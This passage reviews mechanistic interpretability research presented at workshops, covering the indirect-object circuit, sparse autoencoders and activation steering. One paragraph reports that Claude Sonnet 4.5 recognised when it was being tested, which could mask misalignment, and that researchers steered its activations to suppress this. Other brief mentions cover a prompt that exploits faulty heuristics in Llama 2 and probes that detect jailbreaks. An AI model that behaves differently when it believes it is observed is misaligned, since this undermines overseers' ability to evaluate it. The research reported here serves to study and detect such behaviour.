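The other track tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular intermediate result, such as the carried digit in two-digit addition. In 23 + 45 the units add up to 8, so nothing is carried, while in 27 + 46 they add up to 13, so a 1 is carried. A method proposes a feature, some part or transformation of the activations, that holds the carried digit. The evaluation copies that feature's value from a run on the second sum into a run on the first. If the feature holds the carried digit and nothing else, the model should answer 78, because the tens become 2 + 4 + 1 =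 7 and the units stay at 8. An answer of 73 would mean that the swap had transferred the whole second sum. The score is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. Geiger and colleagues had brought this test to BlackboxNLP five years earlier.

On MIB's original tests, methods that learned the feature from examples did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's raw activations. The only team to enter this track of the competition improved on those results with two methods, one using low-dimensional projections of the activations and the other using non-linear projections. The second method's success suggests that some intermediate results do not lie along simple directions. Csordás and colleagues had found the same in their small recurrent networks. But non-linear methods are also more flexible, so they are open to a similar objection to the one raised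 against powerful probes, that the method may construct the variable itself rather than find it in the model.

The competition had few entrants, and two members of one circuit team, Arad and Belinkov, also helped to run it. The leaderboard stayed open to new methods afterwards.

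## Sparse autoencoders and circuits at the ICML 2024 workshop

Researchers presented circuit papers at machine-learning workshops before mechanistic interpretability had its own workshop. In 2023, some appeared at the NeurIPS workshop Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (ATTRIB), which covered work tracing a model's behaviour to its training data or components. Syed, Rager and Conmy presented their attribution patching paper there, a year before it appeared at BlackboxNLP. In *Forbidden Facts*, also presented there, Tony Wang, Miles Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, to complete a factual statement without giving the correct answer. They divided the model into more than 1,000 components and found that about 35 were enough to suppress the answer reliably. Many of these relied on faulty heuristics, and the researchers designed a prompt to exploit one of those heuristics.

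XAI in Action, another NeurIPS workshop that year, focused on applying explanation methods, so researchers had less reason to submit circuit papers there. The two ATTRIB papers show that circuit work was appearing at NeurIPS workshops by 2023, but not how common it was.

ICML held its first workshop devoted to mechanistic interpretability in July 2024. The table sorts 13 of the workshop's 93 papers, including the five that won prizes or honourable mentions. Because the sample was selected, and the other eight papers lean towards sparse autoencoders and one much-studied circuit, the table can't be used to estimate any family's share of all 93.

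| | Prize papers and honourable mentions | Eight other papers |
|---|---|---|
| **Method family** | | |
| Interpretable by design, input attribution, concept attribution, probing | 0 | 0 |
| Intervention on internals or circuit analysis | 1 | 3 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1 | 3 |
| Other | 3 | 2 |
| **Model type** | | |
| Transformer language model | 5 | 6 |
| Image network | 0 | 1 |
| Other or none | 0 | 1 |

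Transformers trained on board games or arithmetic count as language models here, because they too predict the next token. *Learning to Grok* (He and colleagues, 2024) studies such models on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The smallest model that could solve unfamiliar problems had two transformer blocks, and deeper models gained the ability and then lost it as training continued.

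Some papers were closer to practical concerns. Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that, for several concepts, a reasonable change to the prompt could make these vectors fail. In *Challenges in Mechanistically Interpreting Model Representations*, Golechha and Dao (2024) looked for representations of dishonesty in Mistral 7B and concluded that the field's established methods were insufficient. Ecosyste.ms' reading list *Awesome-Interpretability-in-Large-Language-Models* groups the prize papers with other titles that appear to come from the workshop, on how Llama models process several languages and on removing knowledge from a model.

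*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a mostly theoretical paper by Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), won first prize. They started from the common assumption that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations, and worked out how the directions for related concepts should be arranged. For example, the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", so that moving from "animal" to "mammal" doesn't change how animal-like a word is. They checked this on Google's Gemma with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

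*InversionView*, by Huang, Panwar, Goyal and Hahn (Saarland University, 2024), won the second prize. It trains a second model to generate inputs whose activations nearly match a given activation. If every generated sentence has the same subject but a different verb, the activation holds information about the subject but not the verb. Unlike a probe, the method doesn't require the researcher to guess in advance what information to look for.

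The other three prize papers are about how far people should trust interpretability methods. Half of the attribution papers at WHI 2018 addressed much the same question for saliency maps. Knowing one circuit well makes the argument easier to follow.

### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model completes a sentence with a name. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object of the last clause, not "John", its subject. They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

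Their main measure was the margin, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences the margin averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. These figures make the model look better than it is because they compare only two words; its average probability for the right name was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of the same model and task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%, probably under a stricter criterion.

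A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together follow roughly the same steps.

| Heads | What they do | How Wang and colleagues found them |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers (3) | Attend to "Mary" from the last word and copy the name to the output | Patching the direct path from each head to the output |
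| Negative name movers (2) | Lower the score of the name they attend to | The same search |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" | Patching paths into the name movers |
| Duplicate token heads (3) | Detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier word | Patching paths into the S-inhibition heads |
| Induction heads (4) | Detect the repetition by way of the word after the first "John" | The same search |
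| Previous token heads (2) | Copy "John" to the next position, where induction heads use it | Patching paths into the induction heads |
| Backup name movers (8) | Copy "Mary" if the usual name movers are disabled | Disabling the name movers and searching again |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using a variant of activation patching called path patching. In ordinary patching, a change spreads through all later layers, so a large effect could be direct or could pass through other heads. Path patching restricts the change to chosen routes. To find the name movers, they replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names, and recorded the change in the margin. Only a few heads had much effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer, counting from zero) reduced the margin sharply,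 while patching 10.7 and 11.10 increased it.

Wang and colleagues then checked whether the three heads copy names. On average, 59% of the heads' attention from the last word of the sentence went to "Mary". In a separate test, they took the activation at a name, applied the part of a head's parameters that determines what it writes, and looked at which words scored highest. For the three heads, the same name was among the top five over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

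The two negative heads are odder, since they make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads reduce the model's loss when it is wrong by making its predictions less confident. McDougall and colleagues later explained one of them, head 10.7, at BlackboxNLP as suppressing words that earlier layers have copied.

### Measuring faithfulness

To test whether the heads they had identified could do the task by themselves, Wang and colleagues disabled every attention head outside the circuit and measured the margin again. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers depend on its usual level, so they instead replaced each output with its average over sentences from the same template that contained three random names. This average preserves the grammar and where names belong in the sentence, but not which names they are.

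A circuit is faithful if its margin, with everything else in the model averaged out, is close to the whole model's average margin. The whole model's average margin was 3.56 and the circuit's was 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the original.

This figure covers less of the model than it seems to, because the researchers disabled only attention heads. They kept the transformer's MLP layers, which are small networks that process each position separately. Removing any one MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all of those after the first left the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore describes how names move between positions without explaining much of the remaining computation.

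Faithfulness can also hide missing parts. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the margin fell by only about 5%, since the backup heads took over. A circuit without backup heads could score well on faithfulness and still give the wrong prediction of what happens when someone disables a name mover. They added a second criterion, completeness, to catch such cases. For any set K of heads in the circuit, disabling K should have about the same effect on the circuit as on the whole model:

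F(C without K) ≈ F(M without K).

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers have to sample them or search for ones on which the circuit does badly. The third criterion, minimality, requires every head to matter in at least some situation. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit did much better than a simpler one that was also faithful, but that it failed the hardest tests.

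Two years later, Shi and colleagues applied stricter statistical tests to six published circuits, including this one, in the third-prize paper, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). They tested whether each circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to that circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary.

For the first criterion, they tested whether the circuit and the whole model are equally likely to outscore each other on a given input. This is harder to pass than a comparison of averages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a circuit scores 0.1 below the model on 80 sentences and 0.4 above it on the other 20. The average difference is zero, so the circuit looks perfectly faithful, but it scores lower on 80% of the sentences and would fail. For the second criterion, the rest of the model should give no useful information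 about the answer once the circuit is disabled. For the third, they removed one connection at a time from the circuit and compared the damage with that from removing a connection they had added at random. If the damage is no greater, the original connection was probably unnecessary too.

Two of the six circuits were synthetic, with the algorithm written into the model's parameters by hand. Both behaved as an ideal circuit should, so the tests can evidently detect a real circuit. The four that researchers had discovered in trained models, including the indirect-object circuit, met the criteria to varying degrees. In trained models, being a circuit may be a matter of degree, with a small set of components producing most of the behaviour and many others contributing the rest.

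Another worry is that findings from years of work on one small model from 2019 may not apply to other models. Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked several tasks through training in models of different sizes. They found that the heads performing a step could change while the overall algorithm stayed the same, and that similar algorithms appeared in larger models. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba*, repeated the name task on a model that is not a transformer. Most of the relevant information seemed to pass through layer 39, which moved each name forward by one position. They were able to adapt the standard tools to Mamba but recovered only part of the circuit.

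The indirect object identification circuit has become a worse test case because it is so well known that an AI agent that appears to discover it may be reproducing it from its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's name movers and S-inhibition heads but credits the work to Anthropic, although most of the researchers were at Redwood Research.

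### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

A list of heads doesn't show what information passes between them. That information is hard to read from the individual numbers in the activations, often called neurons, because a single neuron commonly responds to several unrelated things, such as legal text and the names of fruit. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied in small models in 2022. On this view, a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps a little with the others.

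The simplest case has three features and two neurons. Arrange the three directions like the spokes of a wheel, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The first neuron responds to all three features, so it can't be labeled with just one of them. But the model can still recover a feature that occurs alone. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the activations are (1, 0). Their dot products with the three feature directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero leaves only feature 1.

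The arrangement fails when features occur together. If features 1 and 2 are both present at full strength, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the same calculation returns 0.5 for each instead of 1. Such errors do little harm if they are rare. Most features of language are absent from most text, so two overlapping features will seldom appear together, and representing extra features adds little error.

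The theory of superposition explains polysemantic neurons well, but the evidence from large models is indirect because nobody has a list of the features such a model contains. The organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop were enthusiastic about methods built on the theory, but listed "how and whether" models use superposition among the open problems.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

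If activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, it should be possible to find the set. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this with no labels, using only a large collection of activations from one place in the model. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths f, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ), x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

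ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and b_d is a constant that the decoder adds. An activation in GPT-2 Small typically contains 768 numbers, and a dictionary for these activations might have 24,576 features, 32 times as many.

With so many features, rebuilding the activation is easy and proves nothing. The training loss therefore also penalises the total strength of the features in use:

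loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and a larger λ leads to fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. The decoder's directions have to keep a fixed length. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by making every fᵢ tiny and every direction enormous, without using fewer features.

The three features above show what the loss rewards. Take λ = 0.1 and set the constants to zero.

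| Activation | Features used | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Feature 1 at strength 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0) | Feature 1 at strength 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.095 | 0.0975 |
| (0.5, 0.87) | Features 1 and 2, each at strength 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (0.5, 0.87) | A fourth feature pointing along (0.5, 0.87), at strength 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The autoencoder is exactly right in the first row, but the loss is lower in the second because the penalty favors slightly understating every feature, an effect known as shrinkage. The last two rows show a more serious problem. If features 1 and 2 often occur together, the autoencoder can halve the penalty by learning a single feature for the combination. "Red" and "triangle" might become "red triangle", and a researcher reading the dictionary could not tell that the model represents them separately.

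Newer designs address shrinkage. A topK autoencoder drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the K strongest features for each input, while a gated autoencoder computes separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is. With either design, training still favors merging features.

After training, a researcher reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature. The name is a guess about what the passages have in common. To find out whether the model uses the feature, the researcher has to change it and observe the effect, as with a direction found by a probe.

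### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

Most early sparse autoencoders were trained on MLP layers or the residual stream. Kissane and colleagues trained theirs on the outputs of attention heads and found features that respond to the general subject of a passage, the few preceding words, or repeated text. In GPT-2 Small, they trained one autoencoder per layer on the concatenated outputs of its 12 heads. Each feature's direction can be split into 12 pieces, one per head, and the length of each piece indicates how much that head contributes.

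They used this to survey the model quickly, reading the ten features to which each head contributed most and judging whether these had anything in common. They estimated that at least 90% of the 144 heads perform several unrelated tasks, which leaves at most 14 that perform only one. The estimate depends on human judgement about what counts as unrelated, and a head whose ten features look different may still perform a single, more abstract task.

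An induction head continues a repeated pattern. After "A B … A", it raises the score of "B". GPT-2 Small has several of these heads, which seemed redundant. From the autoencoder's features, Kissane and colleagues hypothesized that some of the heads need only one matching token and others need a longer match. They tested this on repeated random text, without relying on the autoencoder. After a single matching token, head 5.5 gave about 0.7 of its attention to the right position, while head 5.1 gave less than 0.3 and passed 0.7 only for longer matches.

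They also went back to the indirect-object circuit. Earlier work had identified the right heads and shown that the S-inhibition heads receive information about the position of the repeated name, but not in what form. The autoencoder's features suggested that the model records whether the name came before or after "and". When the researchers replaced "and" with "alongside", the signal weakened, as this idea predicts.

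*Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024) compared feature dictionaries on the same sentences. Because researchers know which names each sentence contains and where they appear, they can build features directly from these labels and test whether an autoencoder's features work as well for editing the activations, for example to replace one name with another. TopK autoencoders almost matched the supervised features, and both TopK and gated autoencoders generally did better than the other designs. Later evidence from other tasks was less favorable to sparse autoencoders.

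Sparse autoencoders were also applied to image models. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used one on a network in which earlier researchers had found neurons that detect curves at various angles, with some angles missing. The autoencoder found additional curve detectors that filled gaps between the known ones. Because the missing angles were known beforehand, this is better evidence for the method than a feature that merely looks sensible.

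### Scoring a dictionary with chess and Othello

No one can list the features that a good dictionary for ordinary text should contain. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, which received an honourable mention, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using small transformers trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. The models' only input is a list of moves, but the moves determine the position on the board, so researchers know exactly whether, for example, there is a knight on f3. Earlier work, including a paper by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg at BlackboxNLP 2023, had shown that linear probes can read the board from an Othello model's activations.

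Karvonen and colleagues treated each feature of the autoencoder as a detector that fires when its strength exceeds some fraction of its maximum. They compared detectors with board facts using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of firings that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that are caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A detector that fires on 100 positions, 80 of which have a knight on f3, has a precision of 0.8. If 120 positions have a knight there, its recall is 0.67 and its F1 is 0.73. *Coverage* takes the score of the best feature for each board fact and averages these scores across all facts. The second measure, *reconstruction*, tests how well the features can be used to rebuild the whole board. It keeps only high-precision features, counts a fact as true if any of the features for that fact fires, and scores the resulting board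 by F1. The scores below come from *Review on dictionary learning for mechanistic interpretability in ICML 2024*.

| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a model with random parameters | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained model | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

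The first row is a control, like the untrained network in Zhang and Bowman's probing study. Its scores are low, so the autoencoder was finding something the model had learned. In Othello, the features together recover almost the whole board, but the best single feature for a fact matches it only moderately well, as one would expect if the autoencoder splits a fact among several features. In chess, for example, five detectors that each catch a different fifth of the knights on f3, with no false alarms, would each have an F1 of only 0.33 but together would reconstruct that square perfectly.

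The autoencoder does much worse than the linear probes, especially in chess. Some gap is expected because the probes, unlike the unsupervised autoencoder, are trained on the correct answers. But the probes' results also show that the information was present in a simple form, and the autoencoder still missed much of it.

Coverage also has weaknesses. It rose as the autoencoder used more features per input, then fell beyond about 150, which could reflect either worse features or a poor choice of threshold. It also depends on how well features match a human description of the board, but a chess model might represent the game in terms of threats or openings instead. Karvonen and colleagues used the scores to develop a new training method, p-annealing, which raises each fᵢ in the penalty to a power p. Training starts at p = 1, the usual penalty, and gradually lowers p, so the penalty depends less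 on how strongly a feature is active and more on whether it is active at all. This improved both the board scores and the standard ones.

### Causes that patching can miss

The other honourable mention went to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024), which challenged patching as a method. Mueller pointed out that researchers who patch or disable a component rely on the counterfactual theory of causation, usually without discussing it. According to this theory, which goes back to David Hume and which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without it. Philosophers have known for decades that the theory handles some cases poorly, and Mueller argued that two of these are common in neural networks.

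The first difficulty is overdetermination. *Review on causality for mechanistic interpretability in ICML 2024* illustrates it in its account of the paper with two people who throw balls at a wine glass, when either ball alone would break it. The glass would still break without the first ball or without the second, so by the counterfactual test neither throw was a cause. Similarly, if two heads both write "Mary" strongly enough to settle the answer, disabling either one alone will show no effect. The backup name movers create a related difficulty, although they become active only after the usual heads have failed.

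In *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda partly addressed this problem by distinguishing between damaging a good run and repairing a bad one. Suppose the output is 1 if either of two heads is active. If both start active, switching one off changes nothing. If both start inactive, switching either one on changes the output from 0 to 1, so repairing finds each head individually. But when the output requires both heads to be active, repairing one at a time misses them, while damaging one at a time finds them. Using both methods doubles the computation and still doesn't cover every arrangement of many components. Testing whole sets of heads, as Wang and colleagues did to check completeness, catches more cases but takes much more computation.

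The second problem Mueller raises is that one event can depend on a second, and the second on a third, without the first depending on the third. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. In a network, suppose that component B copies component A and the output is y = 5 + B − A. Both start at 0, so y = 5. Raising A to 1 also raises B to 1, so y stays at 5. Raising B alone changes y to 6. Patching A therefore has no effect on the output, even though A affects B and B affects the output.

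Dependence passes along a chain from A through B to the output if B lies on every route from A to the output and A can bring about every value of B. Mueller considered this unlikely for single neurons, heads or autoencoder features. Two neurons are connected by 1,000 routes if one layer of 1,000 neurons lies between them, and by a million if two such layers do. All the activations of a layer together would form a bottleneck, but one that large explains very little. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's finding in Mamba also concerned a whole layer, layer 39.

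An automatic method that keeps only components with a measurable effect on the output will discard some that explain how later components get their information. Mueller illustrated this with Pythia 70M, a small open model, continuing a numbered list. An earlier circuit, built from sparse-autoencoder features, included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but it included nothing that fed into that feature. Mueller reran the search, measuring effects on that feature instead of on the model's final prediction, and found a sequence of steps leading to it. Features in the first layer detected particular numbers, those in the next detected lists of numbers, and those after that detected numbers in increasing order. This showed that the layer 3 feature responds mainly to numbers, which the earlier circuit had not made clear.

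This is one case, and Mueller labelled the features by hand, so it doesn't establish how often circuits omit such steps. Measuring effects on every intermediate feature would help find them, but it would also add so many components that nobody could read the result, and some of them would be distractions. For example, Mueller's search found a feature for numbers inside citations, which probably reflected the choice of example texts.

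Someone who wants to edit or shrink a model can reasonably ignore components that don't change its output, so an ordinary circuit may be enough. But predicting how the model will behave on unfamiliar text requires at least some of the omitted intermediate steps. For prediction, Mueller recommended searching for circuits on more varied texts, then testing them on texts that differ from the first set in controlled ways.

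## The NeurIPS workshops of 2024 and 2025

In December 2024 NeurIPS hosted a workshop for researchers who wanted to change a model's behaviour as well as explain it. *Foundation Model Interventions*, by Rodriguez, Blaas and colleagues, invited work on altering the activations of foundation models, or a small part of their weights, to prevent harmful text. Foundation models are large models that people train once and then adapt to many tasks.

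The table sorts the 33 posters on NeurIPS's programme for the event and the 11 papers in the proceedings of the 2025 vision workshop at CVPR. The labels are based mainly on titles. Both columns are best treated as samples, since either workshop may have accepted papers that these lists omit.

| | Interventions workshop, NeurIPS 2024 | Vision workshop, CVPR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Method family** | | |
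| Interpretable by design | 1 of 33 | 0 of 11 |
| Input attribution or surrogate | 0 of 33 | 0 of 11 |
| Concept attribution | 0 of 33 | 0 of 11 |
| Probing | 3 of 33 | 0 of 11 |
| Intervention on internals or circuit analysis | 15 of 33 | 4 of 11 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 3 of 33 | 2 of 11 |
| Other | 11 of 33 | 5 of 11 |
| **Model type** | | |
| Tabular, rule or tree model | 0 of 33 | 0 of 11 |
| Image network | 1 of 33 | 6 of 11 |
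| Recurrent network | 0 of 33 | 0 of 11 |
| Transformer language model | 27 of 33 | 0 of 11 |
| Other or none | 5 of 33 | 5 of 11 |

The number of intervention papers in 2024 could reasonably be anywhere from 13 to 18, because the method is unclear from titles such as "Pay Attention to What Matters". The organisers had specifically asked for interventions, so it is unsurprising that even the low figure is a larger share than at BlackboxNLP that year (9 of 35). Six titles contain "steering" and only one mentions circuits, so most of these researchers were apparently trying to control models without first working out how the models compute their answers.

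### What remained of rules, additive models and attribution

On the same day at the same conference, Srinivas, Moshkovitz and colleagues ran *Interpretable AI*, a workshop for people working on every kind of interpretability. The interventions workshop's *call for papers* ruled out papers submitted to another workshop on the same date, so authors had to choose between the two for each paper.

The organisers of the Interpretable AI Workshop favoured readable models. On the workshop's website, they warned that explanations added after training may be unfaithful, and called it essential to design models that explain themselves. Two of the best-known advocates of that view, Cynthia Rudin and Rich Caruana, gave the opening talks. Rudin spoke on noise and simplicity, and Caruana on the "unexpected success" of readable models for tabular data. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability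 team at Google DeepMind, spoke in the afternoon. In the abstract of his talk, *Sparse Autoencoders* (Nanda, 2024), he promised to assess how well the technique worked and what its biggest problems were.

NeurIPS's programme lists 30 groups of authors without the titles of their papers, so these papers cannot be sorted. Some of the groups are easy to recognise, however. One is the team behind GAMformer, a method for fitting generalized additive models. Such a model has the form

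prediction = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ),

where b is a constant and each fᵢ is a curve that depends on one feature. A doctor can look at the curve for age and read off how much being 70 adds to a patient's predicted risk, whatever the other features are. Ordinary software fits the curves to each new table of data. GAMformer instead passes the table through a transformer that its developers trained on artificial data, and the transformer produces all the curves at once. The transformer itself is as opaque as any other, but the model it returns is readable.

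Stefan Haufe's group, which appears twice, has criticised input attribution with examples simple enough to check by hand. Suppose x₁ = signal + noise, x₂ = the same noise, and the right answer is the signal. The best model computes x₁ − x₂, so an attribution method correctly reports that x₂ matters to the model. But x₂ by itself carries no information about the answer, and a doctor who took x₂ for a symptom of the disease would be wrong. The example fits the distinction Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola drew in 2018 between studying a model and studying its subject matter.

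Workshop papers also still used example-based explanation. Nguyen (2024), in *IAI Workshop @ NeurIPS 2024 paper accepted*, announced a paper on explaining an image classifier's answer with similar images from the most likely classes. The paper had already appeared in a journal.

Researchers were therefore still studying the older methods at the end of 2024, and their leading researchers could fill a day-long workshop at NeurIPS. The field had divided, and the older methods had workshops of their own. Counting only mechanistic workshops would exaggerate how far researchers as a whole had moved to mechanistic work.

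### Activation steering

Steering, the most common theme at the interventions workshop, needs little machinery. To steer a model towards politeness, a researcher runs it on some polite texts and some rude ones, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average activation on polite texts) − (average activation on rude texts).

While the model writes its answer to a new prompt, software replaces the activation h at that layer with

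h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. With two invented activations, averages of (3, 1) for polite texts and (1, 2) for rude ones give v = (2, −1). If a new prompt produces h = (0, 2) and α is 0.5, the steered activation is (1, 1.5). A negative α pushes the model towards rudeness. Activation patching overwrites an activation with one from a particular matching prompt, whereas steering adds the same vector on any prompt. The strength needs care, since a small α may do nothing and a large one can make the text incoherent.

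In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The model appeared to behave perfectly, but it had also become much better at noticing that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference in activations between prompts about being in a test and prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted it while the model ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test, and the researchers could go back to looking for misalignment. Nanda says the field's ambitious work on reverse engineering was of almost no use here. That is a bit strong as a general verdict from one case, but the example shows that a useful intervention may require very little understanding of the model.

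In "Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?", a poster at the interventions workshop, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi tested whether a sparse autoencoder can show which features make up a steering vector. They found that applying the autoencoder directly to the vector gives misleading answers, for two reasons. First, the autoencoder was trained on activations, whereas a steering vector is the difference between two average activations. Subtraction removes whatever the averages have in common, so the vector is unlike anything in the training data. Second, a steering vector can push away from a feature as well as towards one, but the autoencoder allows only positive strengths. For the vector (2, −1) above and a feature pointing along (0, 1), the dot product is −1. The encoder would normally set this to zero, so the explanation would omit the push away from the feature.

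Others at the workshop doubted the steering results. Pres, Ruis and colleagues argued that researchers had relied too much on hand-picked demonstrations. They tested two methods on behaviours such as truthfulness, in settings closer to real use and with baselines, and found some interventions less effective than previously reported. Tan and colleagues had also described steering vectors as fragile at ICML a few months earlier. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of intervening, measuring how often each produced the intended change and how much it reduced the text's coherence. Success varied between features and between models. Methods that translate activations directly into words did better than sparse autoencoders and probes at simple changes, but interventions often damaged the text, and asking for the change in the prompt worked better than intervening.

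### Did sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

According to Nanda, his team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and learned little in the first half of the year, when it was mainly trying to improve scores for readable reconstruction. It learned more once it applied the autoencoders to tasks and compared them with tools that needed less compute.

The team published one such comparison in March 2025, in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The task was to detect harmful requests from a language model's activations, including kinds of request that were absent from the training data, such as jailbreaks. A linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar requests. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A classifier using around 20 features fit the training data but transferred to new kinds of request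 distinctly worse than the probe. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed about half of this gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations also transferred worse than probes trained on the originals, so the autoencoder was probably discarding useful information. The team then moved most of its effort to other work, but kept autoencoders as one tool among several.

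*A is for Absorption*, by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, had described one likely cause at the Interpretable AI workshop. It tested whether autoencoder features could identify a word's first letter, using linear probes as the standard of comparison. Some features that seemed to mean "starts with S" failed to fire on certain words starting with S. The sparsity penalty explains why. The autoencoder could represent "short" with one feature for the word and another for its first letter, but the penalty is lower if the feature for "short" also contains the direction for "starts with S", because the letter feature can then stay off. Someone relying on the letter feature would miss "short" without warning, and a feature for "harmful request" could have similar gaps.

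Because a single task might be unrepresentative, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used 113 classification datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They chose conditions that ought to favour autoencoders: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. For each dataset, they used held-out examples to pick the best of several ordinary classifiers, then repeated the choice with autoencoder-based classifiers added to the list. Autoencoders won on some datasets, but adding them brought no consistent improvement. This test is demanding, since a good method can still add nothing to a strong set of alternatives, but it is the relevant one for a practitioner choosing a tool.

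AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), covers steering as well as detection. It uses 500 concepts, two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and two layers in each. For detection, a method has to distinguish texts that contain the concept from texts that do not. For steering, another language model rates each output from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept (c), follows the instruction (i) and reads fluently (r). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

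score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/r),

and is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A model that mentions the concept constantly but ignores the user's question therefore gets nothing. The figures below are averages over the four settings.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction learned for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
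| Difference in averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was far better for steering than the methods that work on activations. Autoencoders did worse than the difference in average activations at both detection and steering. The linear probe's direction was excellent for detection but even worse than autoencoders for steering. Evidently, a direction that separates two sets of texts does not always shift the model's output from one kind of text to the other.

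The two autoencoder rows differ in how the feature for each concept was chosen. The feature whose automatically written label matched the concept did badly at detection, even though the concepts came from those labels. A feature chosen with labelled examples did much better, so much of the detection gap came from unreliable automatic labels. But choosing features this way loses the main advantage of an unsupervised method, which is that it needs no labelled data, and it did not improve steering.

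Researchers who still used autoencoders had two main replies. One was that people had been steering with the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued this in "SAEs Are Good for Steering - If You Select the Right Features", a poster at NEMI (2025), a regional workshop in New England. They separated features that respond to a pattern in the input from features that change the output in a recognisable way. Few features did both strongly, and features are usually labelled by the inputs they respond to. When the researchers dropped features with little effect on the output, steering scores rose two- to threefold, enough to compete with methods trained on labelled data. This addresses part of AxBench's result, though prompting remained much simpler.

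The second reply, which Nanda himself makes, is that the tests used the wrong kind of task. Researchers who already know which concept they want to detect or change can collect examples and use a probe or a steering vector. They can't do this when they don't know what is driving a model's behaviour, but they can look through a dictionary of features for explanations they had not considered. Nanda calls autoencoders "pretty great" for this. His position is reasonable, but there is less evidence for it, because a surprising hypothesis is harder to score than a classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried using autoencoders to find hidden flaws in datasets, which is close to the use Nanda has in mind, and got similar results from simple baselines.

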